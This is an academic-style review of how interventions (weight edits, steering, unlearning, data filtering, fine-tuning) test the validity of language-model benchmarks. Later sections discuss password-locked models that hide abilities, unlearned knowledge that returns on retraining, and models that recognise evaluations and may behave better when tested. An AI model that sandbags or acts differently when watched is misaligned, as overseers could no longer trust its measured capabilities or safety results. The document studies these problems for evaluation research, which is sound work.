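A single deficit is weaker evidence. Suppose a lesion lowers a patient's score on logic puzzles from 80% to 50% but leaves spelling at 95%. One ability could still serve both tasks, if spelling needs so little of it that the patient has enough left. But suppose a different lesion lowers another patient's spelling from 95% to 60% and leaves the puzzles at 80%. If both scores depended on the amount p of one ability, and neither score ever fell as p rose, then

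puzzle score = f(p) and spelling score = g(p)

The puzzle scores imply that the first patient has less of the ability, and the spelling scores imply that the second patient has less. Both can't be true, so the two tasks don't depend on one ability in this way. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* gives the general proof.

*Systemic neuropsychology* notes that double dissociations can also arise in distributed networks without separable components, so the proof doesn't show that each task has its own part of the brain or network. For example, *Dissociating visuo-spatial and verbal working memory* reproduced a double dissociation in a model with no dedicated verbal or spatial modules. The tasks differed mainly in which features of the material the model encoded.

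This objection doesn't refute the claim that two tasks have different causes, because the causal account requires an attribute to exist but not to have its own location. It does make the causes harder to name, since they might be abilities such as memory and reasoning or features of the particular tasks.

### Removing the directions that few texts use

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) used the curvature of the loss to look for the weights responsible for memorised text. Curvature measures how sharply a model's prediction error rises as its weights move away from their trained values in a given direction.

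For a single memorised passage, the curvature is high in the directions that the passage depends on. But different passages depend on different directions, so when the researchers average over a lot of text, each of these directions looks almost flat. Directions that many texts use keep a high average curvature. The edit therefore removes the flattest directions:

1. Run about 20 million tokens through the model. For each weight matrix W, record the activations that enter it and the gradients of the loss at its output.
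2. Find the main directions v in the activations and u in the gradients, and the strength of each, μ and λ.
3. Split W into components, one for each pair of directions. The size of a component is uᵀWv, and its estimated curvature is λ × μ.
4. Keep the components with the highest curvature until they account for 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero.

Suppose the gradient directions have strengths 3 and 1, and the activation directions 4 and 1. The four components have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1, which add up to 20. The largest accounts for 60% of the total, so the edit removes the other three.

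Merullo and colleagues edited two of the three MLP matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25 of OLMo-2 7B. Their ranking needs no test questions, so it avoids the circularity of *Benchmark Profiling*, though they did use memorised passages to choose which layers to edit. They compared the edit with BalancedSubnet, which learns which individual weights to switch off so that the model gets worse at chosen memorised passages but not at other text. The table shows accuracy in percent:

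| Test | Original model | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting training text | 99.9 | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| Reciting historical quotations | 99.9 | 16.1 | 60.0 |
| PopQA, facts from memory | 80.7 | 59.8 | 77.9 |
| TriviaQA, facts from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| TriviaQA with a source text | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| GSM8K | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |
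| Logical deduction, three objects | 56.4 | 60.8 | 56.8 |
| Boolean expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |
| Sports understanding | 84.0 | 83.2 | 66.4 |

The curvature edit nearly eliminated recitation, and it lowered scores on facts and arithmetic much more than on logic. General damage is an unlikely explanation, because perplexity on ordinary text rose only from 19.0 to 22.8. Accuracy fell most on rare kinds of fact. It dropped by 78% of its original value on questions about who runs a company, but hardly changed on questions about countries' largest cities.

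However, this is a single dissociation. Merullo and colleagues report no edit that impairs logic but spares recitation, so logic may be less sensitive to damage than recitation.

Their results contain a double dissociation, but between an odd pair of tasks. The curvature edit lowered scores on multi-step arithmetic by 17.6 points and on sports understanding, which asks whether sentences about sport are plausible, by 0.8. BalancedSubnet lowered arithmetic scores by 2.0 points and sports understanding scores by 17.6. Few people would conclude from this that judging sentences about sport is a basic ability of language models. BalancedSubnet sometimes makes the model repeat a meaningless word, which may have disrupted the sports task for unrelated reasons. A researcher who searches the 27 tasks in this set for such a pair may well find one, so it is better to choose the pair in advance.

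The small gains in logic are also doubtful. Merullo and colleagues illustrate them with the expression "False or not (True) and False", which the original model got wrong and the edited model correctly evaluated as False. But the edited model made two mistakes on the way to that answer. It grouped the terms in the wrong order, and it wrote that "False or not (True)" is True.

### Why the fall in arithmetic matters

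After the curvature edit, arithmetic behaved more like recall of facts than like logic, although researchers commonly count it as reasoning. Han and colleagues put arithmetic and logic in the same domain because both draw on the same brain network in people.

In one GSM8K problem, the edited model set up the sum correctly but added it wrong. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The original and edited models wrote the same steps and reached 20 + 80 + 160, but the original model correctly answered 260 and the edited model answered 220.

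The edited model still set up the right additions but got the sums wrong. A GSM8K score therefore depends on at least two things, setting up a problem and calculating the result, and a drop in the score doesn't show which has changed.

The result doesn't show that OLMo memorised the answers to its sums, either. Merullo and colleagues suggest that it may have, but also that exact calculation may need directions the model rarely uses for anything else. Such a direction could even contain a sophisticated method.

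### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found that language models do arithmetic by neither reciting memorised answers nor following a general procedure. They studied four models, mainly Llama3-8B, on problems such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the end of the prompt, and MLPs in the second half of the network produce the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, are enough for most of the model's performance.

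Each of these neurons tends to follow a simple rule. One is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. If another neuron promotes numbers that end in 8, the two together favour 158, 168 and 178, and neurons with other rules can single out 158. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one such rule.

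They then deleted all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on problems that the rule covered, and by less on other problems. It did not fall further partly because several rules support each answer. Deleting neurons from several of the rules that covered a problem reduced accuracy much more than deleting the same number from rules that did not cover it.

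A rule about results between 150 and 180 covers thousands of different sums, so a model that uses it isn't reciting memorised answers. But the rule isn't a general procedure like column subtraction, which works on numbers of any length. Nikankin and colleagues tested only numbers that the model processes as single tokens, up to about 1,000 in Llama3-8B. They warn that models that process one digit at a time may work differently.

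Such rules could explain the effect of the curvature edit. If each rule helps with only some sums, the weights that implement it would have a low average curvature, and removing them would impair the model's arithmetic even if it had memorised no sums. This is a guess, since the two studies used different models.

On the causal account, three-digit subtraction can be a valid test of this collection of rules, but it would be a poor test of the ability to subtract in general. Legal moves were similarly a valid test of Othello-GPT's board representation, which also arose from local rules.

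### A direction between recall and reasoning

In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to control the balance between recall and reasoning by steering a model along a single direction in its activations. They found this direction by comparing the model's activations on reasoning questions with those on memory questions.

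The reasoning questions came from GSM8K and its multilingual version, MGSM. The memory questions came from PopQA and the humanities part of a Chinese exam benchmark. Hong and colleagues divided MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic subjects, using GPT-4o's ratings of how much reasoning each question required.

Hong and colleagues steered four models with 7 to 9 billion weights towards reasoning on the reasoning questions and towards memory on the memory questions. Scores rose by about 8 points on average on each half of MMLU-Pro, but by only 1 to 3 points on the other four benchmarks. The largest gain was 15.5 points, for Gemma2-9B on the reasoning half of MMLU-Pro. Because they chose the direction of steering to suit each benchmark and tuned its strength on separate questions, these gains don't show whether improving performance on one kind of question worsens it on the other.

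Another experiment by Hong and colleagues does address this. Steering the models towards memory raised scores on the memory half of MMLU-Pro and lowered them on GSM-Symbolic, a set of 5,000 variations on 100 GSM8K problems. Scores on the original GSM8K fell less, and rose slightly when the steering was weak. The researchers suspect that the models had seen GSM8K in training and partly answered it from memory.

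It is less clear what the direction represents. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) found a similar direction in the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B that separated 200 reasoning questions from 200 factual ones with 99.75% accuracy. But a classifier that used only the words in the questions was 96% accurate, so the direction might represent vocabulary such as "how many" rather than reasoning. Hong and colleagues' direction works across subjects and languages, which counts against an explanation based on vocabulary alone, although GPT-4o may have relied on similar cues when it rated the questions.

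Nabi also compared the model with a version trained further by reinforcement learning on GSM8K. A single direction still separated the questions, but it had turned by about 63° on average. Researchers therefore can't assume that the old direction will still work for steering a model after further training.

Even if the direction controls reasoning, it may only influence which strategy a model uses. Someone told to work out an answer carefully may do better without becoming a better reasoner. Harding and Sharadin similarly argue that prompts can raise a model's score without changing its capability.

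### Whether "reasoning" names one attribute

GSM8K falls on opposite sides of the two contrasts. Hong and colleagues use it to define reasoning, but in Merullo and colleagues' experiment, performance on it falls along with recall of facts. Both findings can be right, because the first contrast separates kinds of question and the second separates widely used weights from rarely used ones. However, neither contrast reveals a single attribute called reasoning.

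Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, report a direct double dissociation. Disabling recall components lowered accuracy by 15% on recall questions and 2% on reasoning questions, while disabling reasoning components lowered it by 3% on recall questions and 14% on reasoning questions. However, they had only 30 questions of each kind, so the larger drops amount to four or five questions. Some of the reasoning questions also hardly needed reasoning. For example, one stated that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asked which continent Paris is in. They claim in the abstract that the pattern is consistent across three model families, but the experiments they describe use only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

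The evidence from larger models is uneven. Nikankin and colleagues found similar arithmetic rules in Llama3-70B, and Han and colleagues separated formal, physical and social reasoning in models with up to 123 billion weights. But nobody seems to have repeated the curvature edit on a language model with more than 7 billion weights, or Hong and colleagues' steering experiments on one with well over 9 billion.

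So far, several attributes explain the results better than one does. Calculation seems separable from logic, and even subtraction consists partly of rules that researchers can remove separately. It is less certain whether solving logic puzzles and setting up word problems share a cause that recall and calculation lack.

To find out, researchers could write two kinds of word problem, one with a simple story and hard sums and the other with a complicated story and very easy sums. The curvature edit should reduce performance more on the first kind. They would then need an intervention that impairs performance on the second kind and on logic puzzles, but not on calculation or recall of facts. They should choose its target using questions that aren't in these tests, and check that the tests are about equally sensitive to general damage.

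If one intervention impaired performance on both complicated stories and logic puzzles in several formats, that would be good evidence of a shared attribute worth calling "reasoning". If researchers could instead impair performance on each without affecting the other, even this narrower use of the word would cover more than one attribute.

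## Knowledge removed or installed by training

Researchers who delete weights have to work out afterwards what the model lost. Training gives them more control over the attribute, especially when it is knowledge of a fact. They can teach a model facts that appear nowhere else, withhold facts from it, or train it to forget facts it already knows. If a test measures knowledge, its scores should change accordingly.

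### Facts that a model can recite but not report

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, created biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. They chose nearly all of these details at random, so a model could learn them only from the biographies. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) uses similar biographies and also points out that nobody can derive one fact in them from the others, so questions about these facts test recall without reasoning.

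The experiment had three steps:

1. Train a small model from scratch on six-sentence biographies of all 100,000 people.
2. Train it further on questions and answers about half of them, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", so that it learns how to answer.
3. Ask the same questions about the other half. The model has read their biographies but has seen no questions about them.

When each person had one biography, with the sentences always in the same order, the model learned the text almost perfectly. As it read a biography, it predicted the first token of each detail more than 99% of the time. But it answered only 9.7% of the questions about the second half of the people correctly. Larger models and up to 1,350 passes through the biographies didn't solve the problem. Varying the text did:

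| Biographies of each person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One wording, fixed order | 9.7% |
| One wording, in five shuffled orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, fixed order | 41% |
| Five wordings, shuffled | 96.6% |

Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to find out why. In the model trained on a single fixed biography per person, a probe could hardly predict the employer from the activations just after the person's name, and succeeded only at the word immediately before the employer. The model had apparently learned something like "the person born on this date who studied this subject at this university works at Meta", so a question that gave only the name lacked the necessary cues. The birth date, which always came straight after the name, was the detail the model recalled most accurately, at 33%. When the model was trained on five shuffled wordings per person instead, a probe could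 predict all six details almost perfectly from the name alone.

Both models store the employer, since both produce it at the right point in the biography. They differ in what prompts them to produce it. The questions are therefore a good test of whether a model associates the employer with the name, but a model can fail them and still have stored the employer. Someone who relied on the questions would conclude that the first model had never been trained on the biographies.

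The timing of the questions also matters. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half the people into the original training, a model trained on only one biography per person correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half. The biographies were the same, but the model had learned to store them in a form it could use to answer questions.

Something similar seems to happen in large models trained on ordinary text. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tests 13 models on facts from Wikipedia and estimates that the strongest store over 95% of these facts. These models err mainly because they fail to recall facts they have stored, most often when the fact is rare or the question is reversed. Letting a model reason before it answers can help it recall a fact, so testing it without reasoning may understate what it has stored.

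### Abilities that need a password

A model can also have an ability that doesn't show in its ordinary score. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it does well on a representative set of problems. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do well on them. A prompt that supplies the capability doesn't count as reasonable. For example, asking a model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but giving it a French–English dictionary is not.

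Researchers trained strong models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The problems covered programming, mathematics, explaining faults in code, and academic questions from MMLU. Adding the password raised the score on the same problems without changing the weights, so the researchers knew that the low score was not due to a lack of ability.

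Greenblatt and colleagues then tried to restore the high scores without the password by training the models on good answers. On tasks that required long answers, a single example often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains little information. Training on one subject also improved answers on others, even when each subject had its own password. One worked solution can't teach a model to program, so recovery after a single example is good evidence that the model already had the ability.

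The result is harder to interpret when an ability returns slowly or not at all. When the researchers only told the model whether its answers were right, training often failed to recover its mathematical ability, even though the ability was present. Because the model had learned to imitate one that was very weak at mathematics, it rarely produced a correct answer for training to reinforce.

Abilities hidden for other reasons may also be harder to recover. In an experiment with small networks, those that learned the password rule from the start needed two to four times as many examples as those that learned it later. The lock is also a simple rule, and Greenblatt and colleagues had trained the strong behaviour for exactly these tasks, which may have made it easier to recover.

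### How unlearning is trained and scored

Password-locked models keep an ability that researchers have deliberately hidden. In unlearning, researchers train a model further in order to remove chosen knowledge or abilities. Ideally, the result would behave like a model trained from scratch without the unwanted material. Since retraining a large model is very expensive, most methods start from the finished model and use two sets of text, a forget set and a retain set. A simple method minimises

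total loss = α × (loss on the retain set) − (loss on the forget set)

The minus sign rewards the model for predicting the forget set badly, while the first term rewards it for still predicting other text well. A larger α protects other knowledge more. Another method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), disturbs the model's activations on the forget set and penalizes changes to them on the retain set. Researchers can also train a model on wrong answers.

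*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test that many later studies of unlearning adopted. Its multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry stand in for knowledge that could help someone cause serious harm. Researchers compare a model's accuracy on about 3,700 of these questions with its accuracy on MMLU (*Distinguishable Deletion*, 2026). Successful unlearning should lower the WMDP score towards the 25% expected from guessing and leave the MMLU score roughly unchanged.

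This check for a selective effect can detect general damage, but it assumes that the score on the forgotten topic depends on the knowledge, which a validity study needs to test. A model that had learned to answer badly on that topic, like a password-locked model without its password, would also pass.

### Retraining on other facts

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal by comparing a model's weights with what they would have been if the fact had been different. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If a model has lost this information, its weights should be the same as if the correct answer had been 1949, apart from random variation in training.

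Nobody can check this directly in a large model, so they devised an indirect test:

1. Collect facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. Use an unlearning method on all of them.
3. Retrain the model on four-fifths of the facts.
4. Test it on the remaining fifth.

Retraining can teach the model the facts in the third step and encourage it to answer such questions again, but it can't teach the model the year of an unrelated event. If accuracy on the last fifth recovers, the unlearning must have suppressed that knowledge without removing it.

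Deeb and Roger mainly tested Llama 3 8B, with RMU, the loss formula above, and training on wrong answers. They used years of historical events, questions from MMLU, and a version of WMDP without questions that shared information. The original model had learned all of this material during pretraining, its initial training on a large body of text. Every method had a recovery rate of at least 88%, as long as it had not done much damage to other knowledge. The rate is

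recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy after retraining) / (original model's accuracy after the same retraining)

The recovery rate is accuracy after retraining divided by the original accuracy, so it overstates the share of lost accuracy that returned. Suppose the original model scores 70%, unlearning lowers this to 30%, and retraining raises it to 61.6%. The recovery rate is 61.6 / 70 = 88%, but the model has regained 31.6 of the 40 points it lost, or 79%. A model that guessed among four answers would score about 25%, which is a recovery rate of 36%.

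Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, cite an experiment by Łucki and colleagues in which RMU lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%. Accuracy rose to 62.4% after very brief training on material the model was meant to keep, a recovery of 94% of the loss.

Deeb and Roger also tried their test on a model that they knew had kept the information. They taught it invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98% of questions correctly. They then made it unlearn some of the birthdays by changing only the second half. The first half still contained the knowledge, but accuracy on those birthdays fell to 35%, compared with 82% on birthdays the model was supposed to keep. Retraining on other birthdays raised accuracy on the unlearned ones to 83%. A model that had never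 learned any of the birthdays reached at most 31.2% after the same kind of retraining, so it learned very little from the retraining itself.

The results differed when the researchers used ordinary unlearning on birthdays the model had learned through fine-tuning. RMU still had a high recovery rate, but the rates for the other two methods were below 35%, not much above what guessing would give if the original model knew nearly all the birthdays. These two methods may have removed most of the information. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easy to reverse. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) also found that models that process both images and text forgot pretrained knowledge more slowly than fine-tuned knowledge. Unlearning experiments that use newly taught facts may therefore overstate how well a method would work on ordinary knowledge.

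The test can miss hidden knowledge. If a method suppressed each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not restore the others. The test also works poorly for broad abilities such as programming, because training on some programs helps a model write others. Reasoning would pose the same problem, so researchers can't easily use the test to show that training has removed a model's ability to reason.

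### A lower score with the attribute intact

These results matter for both conditions of the causal account. Knowledge can remain in the weights after unlearning, as it did in the first half of the layers in Deeb and Roger's experiment, so a low score does not establish that the model no longer has the knowledge.

If unlearning mostly changed how the model uses its knowledge, it does not meet Woodward's conditions for an intervention on that knowledge, so the fall in the score doesn't show that knowledge causes scores on the test. A fall limited to one topic doesn't solve this problem, because training can suppress the use of knowledge on just that topic. Self-repair creates the reverse problem, because other components can compensate for the loss of one that normally contributes to the score, and the score can then stay high.

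A defender of the test might reply that it was meant to measure only knowledge the model can readily use, not everything it stores. Unlearning does reduce usable knowledge, and the score falls as a result. This is a reasonable position, but it limits what the score can show. Such a test is much safer to rely on for a company that wants to know what its chatbot tells ordinary users than for one that plans to publish the weights, which anyone could then train further.

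### Models that never read the material

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by keeping the material out of pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. For some models, they removed documents containing terms connected with the biology topics in WMDP. The strictest filter removed 8 to 9% of documents.

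The filtered models scored much lower than an unfiltered model on WMDP's biology questions, with no apparent loss of knowledge outside biology. They were also slow to learn the missing material when trained on it. Even after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens about the topic, they resisted learning it far better than models that had learned it and then had it suppressed. When O'Brien and colleagues trained both kinds of model on unrelated Wikipedia text, the suppression quickly wore off, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) likewise found that after harmless training, models tended to recover content they had been trained to forget.

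O'Brien and colleagues then gave the models questions together with a passage that contained the answer. The filtered models did well, so they lacked the stored information but could still read about the topic and use what they read. Circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's activations on a chosen topic, impaired answers even when the passage was there, so it affected more than stored knowledge. Filtering is therefore the cleaner manipulation for checking a test of factual recall, although it requires training a new model for each comparison.

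The study also found serious faults in the test. Choosing the longest answer gave 46% accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, and the unfiltered model reached only a little over 50%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a version in which the model rated each answer separately, without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version.

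Scores could also rise without real knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on deliberately false documents about the topic, the models' scores often went up. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models more familiar with the subject's vocabulary, which helped them exploit patterns in the questions.

### Ease of relearning as an indicator

Psychologists have long used relearning to detect memories that people can't recall. In the 1880s, Hermann Ebbinghaus learned lists of syllables, waited until he had forgotten them, and measured how much less time he needed to learn them again. Any time saved showed that some of the original learning remained.

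The same idea distinguishes many unlearned models from models that never saw the material. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) trained both kinds of model on medical text and measured their prediction error. The error fell steeply almost at once in models unlearned with RMU, but gradually in models whose training data had been filtered. In models with 1.8 billion weights, relearning took 13 times as many tokens after individual medical tokens had been filtered out as it did after RMU, but only 1.5 times as many after whole documents had been filtered out.

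However, relearning may teach the model something new. Feng and colleagues trained Phi-1.5, a small model, on some multiple-choice questions about invented authors and tested it on others. Its accuracy on the other questions improved substantially, even though Phi-1.5 was released before anyone had invented these authors, so the questions must have contained patterns that helped it choose the correct answers. If the same improvement had occurred in an unlearned model, researchers could have mistaken it for the return of suppressed knowledge.

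Prompts can supply information as well. Some researchers use a computer search to find a string of tokens that makes an unlearned model answer correctly. Feng and colleagues calculate that 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about 1,500 bits:

100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500

The correct answers to 55% of 1,300 four-choice questions amount to about 1,430 bits, so the string could in principle contain them. This doesn't show that it does, but a string that Feng and colleagues optimised on a model that had memorised the test raised an ordinary model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%.

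The best way to answer this objection is to compare the model with one that never had the knowledge. In Deeb and Roger's control, such a model reached only 31.2% after retraining, compared with 83% for the model with suppressed knowledge. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) includes this comparison in its standard for good measures: they should not show an unlearned model recovering faster than one trained without the material. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) applied the comparison to text from the Harry Potter books. Retraining reversed a common unlearning method within 10 steps, whereas a model with the paper's own design relearned the text at nearly the same rate as a model that had never been trained on the books.

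The models being compared should also start from the same score. A rise from 30% to 60% and one from 45% to 60% end at the same score, but the first looks like a larger recovery. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore used Deeb and Roger's test to compare versions of its models whose accuracy was almost equal before retraining. The newer method still had lower accuracy after retraining, so some progress in unlearning is not an artefact of different starting scores.

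### Speed without knowledge

Even a fair comparison assumes that the speed of relearning depends mainly on how much knowledge remains. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) show in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that this assumption can be false. One of their examples is a model with a single weight, whose value is the model's prediction. The correct answer is either +1 or −1, and the weight starts at 0.

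Suppose the answer is +1, and each training step moves the weight halfway towards its target. After one step on the answer, the weight is 0.5. Three later steps on other examples, with a target of 0, reduce it to 0.0625. The prediction is now very weak, but the positive sign still reveals the answer. The table shows how many steps each version then needs to come within 0.1 of +1:

| Training history | Weight | Contains the answer? | Steps to relearn |
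|---|---|---|---|
| Answer seen last | 0.5 | yes | 3 |
| Answer seen, then three other examples | 0.0625 | yes | 4 |
| Answer never seen | 0 | no | 4 |

In the last two cases, relearning takes equally long although only one of the models contains the answer.

Rosati and colleagues also tested the filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance*. Some changes to a transformer's weights leave all its outputs the same but affect how quickly it learns. After one such change, the unfiltered model took 225 steps instead of 125 to reach 60% accuracy on the questions it was training on. The filtered model took 150. By this measure, the unfiltered model now appeared to have less knowledge than the filtered one, although the change had removed none.

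They conclude that the resistance O'Brien and colleagues reported is an artefact of how the weights represent the model. That seems too strong, since their comparison used three runs of only 293 steps, while the original study used up to 10,000 steps. The comparison also doesn't show that the filtered models had the missing knowledge. The evidence that they lacked it includes the exclusion of documents from their training data and their chance-level scores when they couldn't compare answers. Still, the result shows that slow relearning alone can't establish that knowledge is absent.

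*DETER* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It suppressed learning about a topic throughout pretraining, in addition to filtering out documents, and this more than doubled the retraining needed to relearn the topic compared with filtering alone. The filtered models may have picked up some of the knowledge from the remaining documents, in which case they were not a valid baseline for models without it. Or suppression may have made the topic harder to learn, in which case relearning speed partly measured something other than knowledge.

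Researchers have also tested for remaining knowledge without retraining the model. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) compared 20 measures on 30 small models trained with a set of facts about invented people and 30 trained without them. A measure based on activation patching did best overall on separating the two groups and on stability. The test was fair because each model's training history was known, but such facts may be easier to detect or remove than ordinary knowledge from pretraining.

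*Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) measured how accessible forgotten knowledge remained before retraining. The measure predicted how much a model would recover overall, but not which facts would return. According to the paper, this is because unlearning displaces a pathway that many facts share, and retraining on a few facts reopens it. If that is right, such a measure can show that a model probably still holds much of what it was meant to forget, but not whether it has kept a particular fact.

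## Test practice and awareness of being tested as causes of scores

O'Brien and colleagues found with their false documents that things other than knowledge can raise a score on a knowledge test. Interventions can expose such unwanted causes as well as the attribute a test is meant to measure. Two of these causes, practice at the kind of task in the test and a model's recognition that it is being tested, could affect many benchmarks.

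### Valid and biased at once

Borsboom and colleagues require the attribute to cause variation in the scores, but not to be the only cause. A valid test can therefore still be biased. A test is biased if two test takers with the same amount of the attribute can expect different scores because they differ in some other way.

Suppose models' scores on an exam follow the rule

score = 40 + 5 × knowledge + 7 × practice

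where practice is 1 for a model that has trained on exam-style questions and 0 for any other. A model with a knowledge of 4 and no practice scores 60. A model with a knowledge of 3 and some practice scores 62. More knowledge always raises the score, so the exam meets the causal condition, but the less knowledgeable model comes out ahead.

In this example, practice adds a constant to the score, and a researcher who knew its size could subtract it. Sometimes, though, a cause other than the attribute determines whether the attribute affects the score at all. Students who can't read the language of a history exam, for instance, will do equally badly however much history they know. Differences in their knowledge cause no differences in their scores, so the exam is invalid for them as well as unfair.

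### Practice at the test task

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) distinguishes training on the test task from training on the test's own questions, which everyone regards as cheating. Developers train on the test task when, for example, they add question-and-answer templates to the pretraining data or choose the data mixture that gives the best benchmark results. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider this acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but they suspected it explained much of the apparent progress of newer models.

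They tested 56 base models, which had not yet had the further training that turns a model into a chatbot. The models had between 70 million and 70 billion weights, and the main benchmarks were MMLU and GSM8K. They compared models from before and after November 2023, because technical reports began to mention such practices at about that time. Models trained with more computation usually score higher, so they fitted

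accuracy = chance + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

where C is the computation used in pretraining, c is the point at which accuracy starts to rise above chance, and N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The number θ is then the average lead of the newer models at equal computation.

They then fine-tuned every model on the same data and fitted the formula again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K.

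To check this explanation, they also recreated the lead on purpose, by giving some older models practice and comparing them with the same models without it. Finally, they rewrote two other benchmarks, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, in MMLU's multiple-choice format. The table shows the gaps in percentage points:

| Models compared | Benchmark | Gap at first | Gap after equal practice |
|---|---|---|---|
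| Newer and older | MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| Newer and older | GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Older, with and without practice | MMLU | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| Older, with and without practice | GSM8K | 22.3 | 0.6 |
| Newer and older | ARC-Challenge, multiple-choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| Newer and older | HellaSwag, multiple-choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

None of the remaining gaps was statistically significant. The gaps closed because the older models improved a great deal, often from chance level, while the newer ones improved only a little.

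The newer models' lead on MMLU came mostly from being better at multiple-choice questions. The clearest evidence comes from the cloze format, in which the prompt doesn't list the answer options. The researcher calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, and counts the most probable one as its choice. In this format, newer and older models differed by only 0.1 points on ARC-Challenge, 1.2 on HellaSwag and 0.8 on MMLU. Greater knowledge or memorised answers should have helped in both formats.

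The explanation is less secure for GSM8K, which has no list of options to remove. Training on 600,000 mathematics problems may teach mathematics as well as familiarity with the task. If two pupils of unequal ability score the same after the same long course of tutoring, it doesn't follow that they had differed only in exam technique. In Woodward's terms, the intervention on practice may also have changed the attribute being tested.

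A later method partly addresses this problem. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) prepares models by reinforcement learning at test time, without any training data. Models ranked differently on GSM8K and MathQA, another set of mathematics problems, but the two rankings agreed much better after this preparation. Rankings that already agreed, such as those on GSM8K and a variant of it, still agreed afterwards. Because the models had no worked solutions to learn from, they had less opportunity to learn new mathematics, so unequal familiarity with the tasks is a more likely reason for the original disagreement. But rankings on two tests can agree even if neither test measures the intended attribute.

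All the Pythia models scored at chance on MMLU and GSM8K before they were fine-tuned on practice examples, and afterwards they followed much the same trend as the Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 models. Among older models in general, MMLU scores began to rise above chance at about 10²² operations of pretraining computation. After 64,000 practice examples, they began to rise at about 6 × 10²⁰. Between these two amounts of computation, larger models probably did know more, but without practice their scores didn't reflect it, as with the students who can't read the exam or password-locked models without their password.

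### Looking for a direction that represents testing

A model's recognition of a test matters most for alignment tests, which are meant to show whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Many of them give the model a chance to do something harmful and record what it does. If the model behaves better because it recognises the test, the result will be too favourable. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness", meaning that the model represents the situation as a test or writes that it is one. The term doesn't imply consciousness.

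Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for such a representation in six open models with 7 to 49 billion weights. They reused 16 existing pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model it was talking to a real user, and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They averaged the difference in activations between the paired prompts to get a direction at each layer. They tested the direction on real users' chats and on questions from MASK, a benchmark of honesty. At each model's best layer, the direction ranked a random chat and a random MASK question in the right order more than 70% of the time, where chance is 50%.

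Random directions didn't separate the two groups in this way. However, people's chats also differ from benchmark questions in style and subject, so the direction may partly reflect those differences.

The direction hardly predicted what the models wrote. Heidari and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate 3,000 responses from each model on a scale from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (adapting strategically to the test). GPT-5.4 gave a 0 to at least 93.9% of each model's responses. The correlation between these ratings and the position along the direction was below 0.19 at every layer, and in four of the six models the highest correlation was no better than that for random directions.

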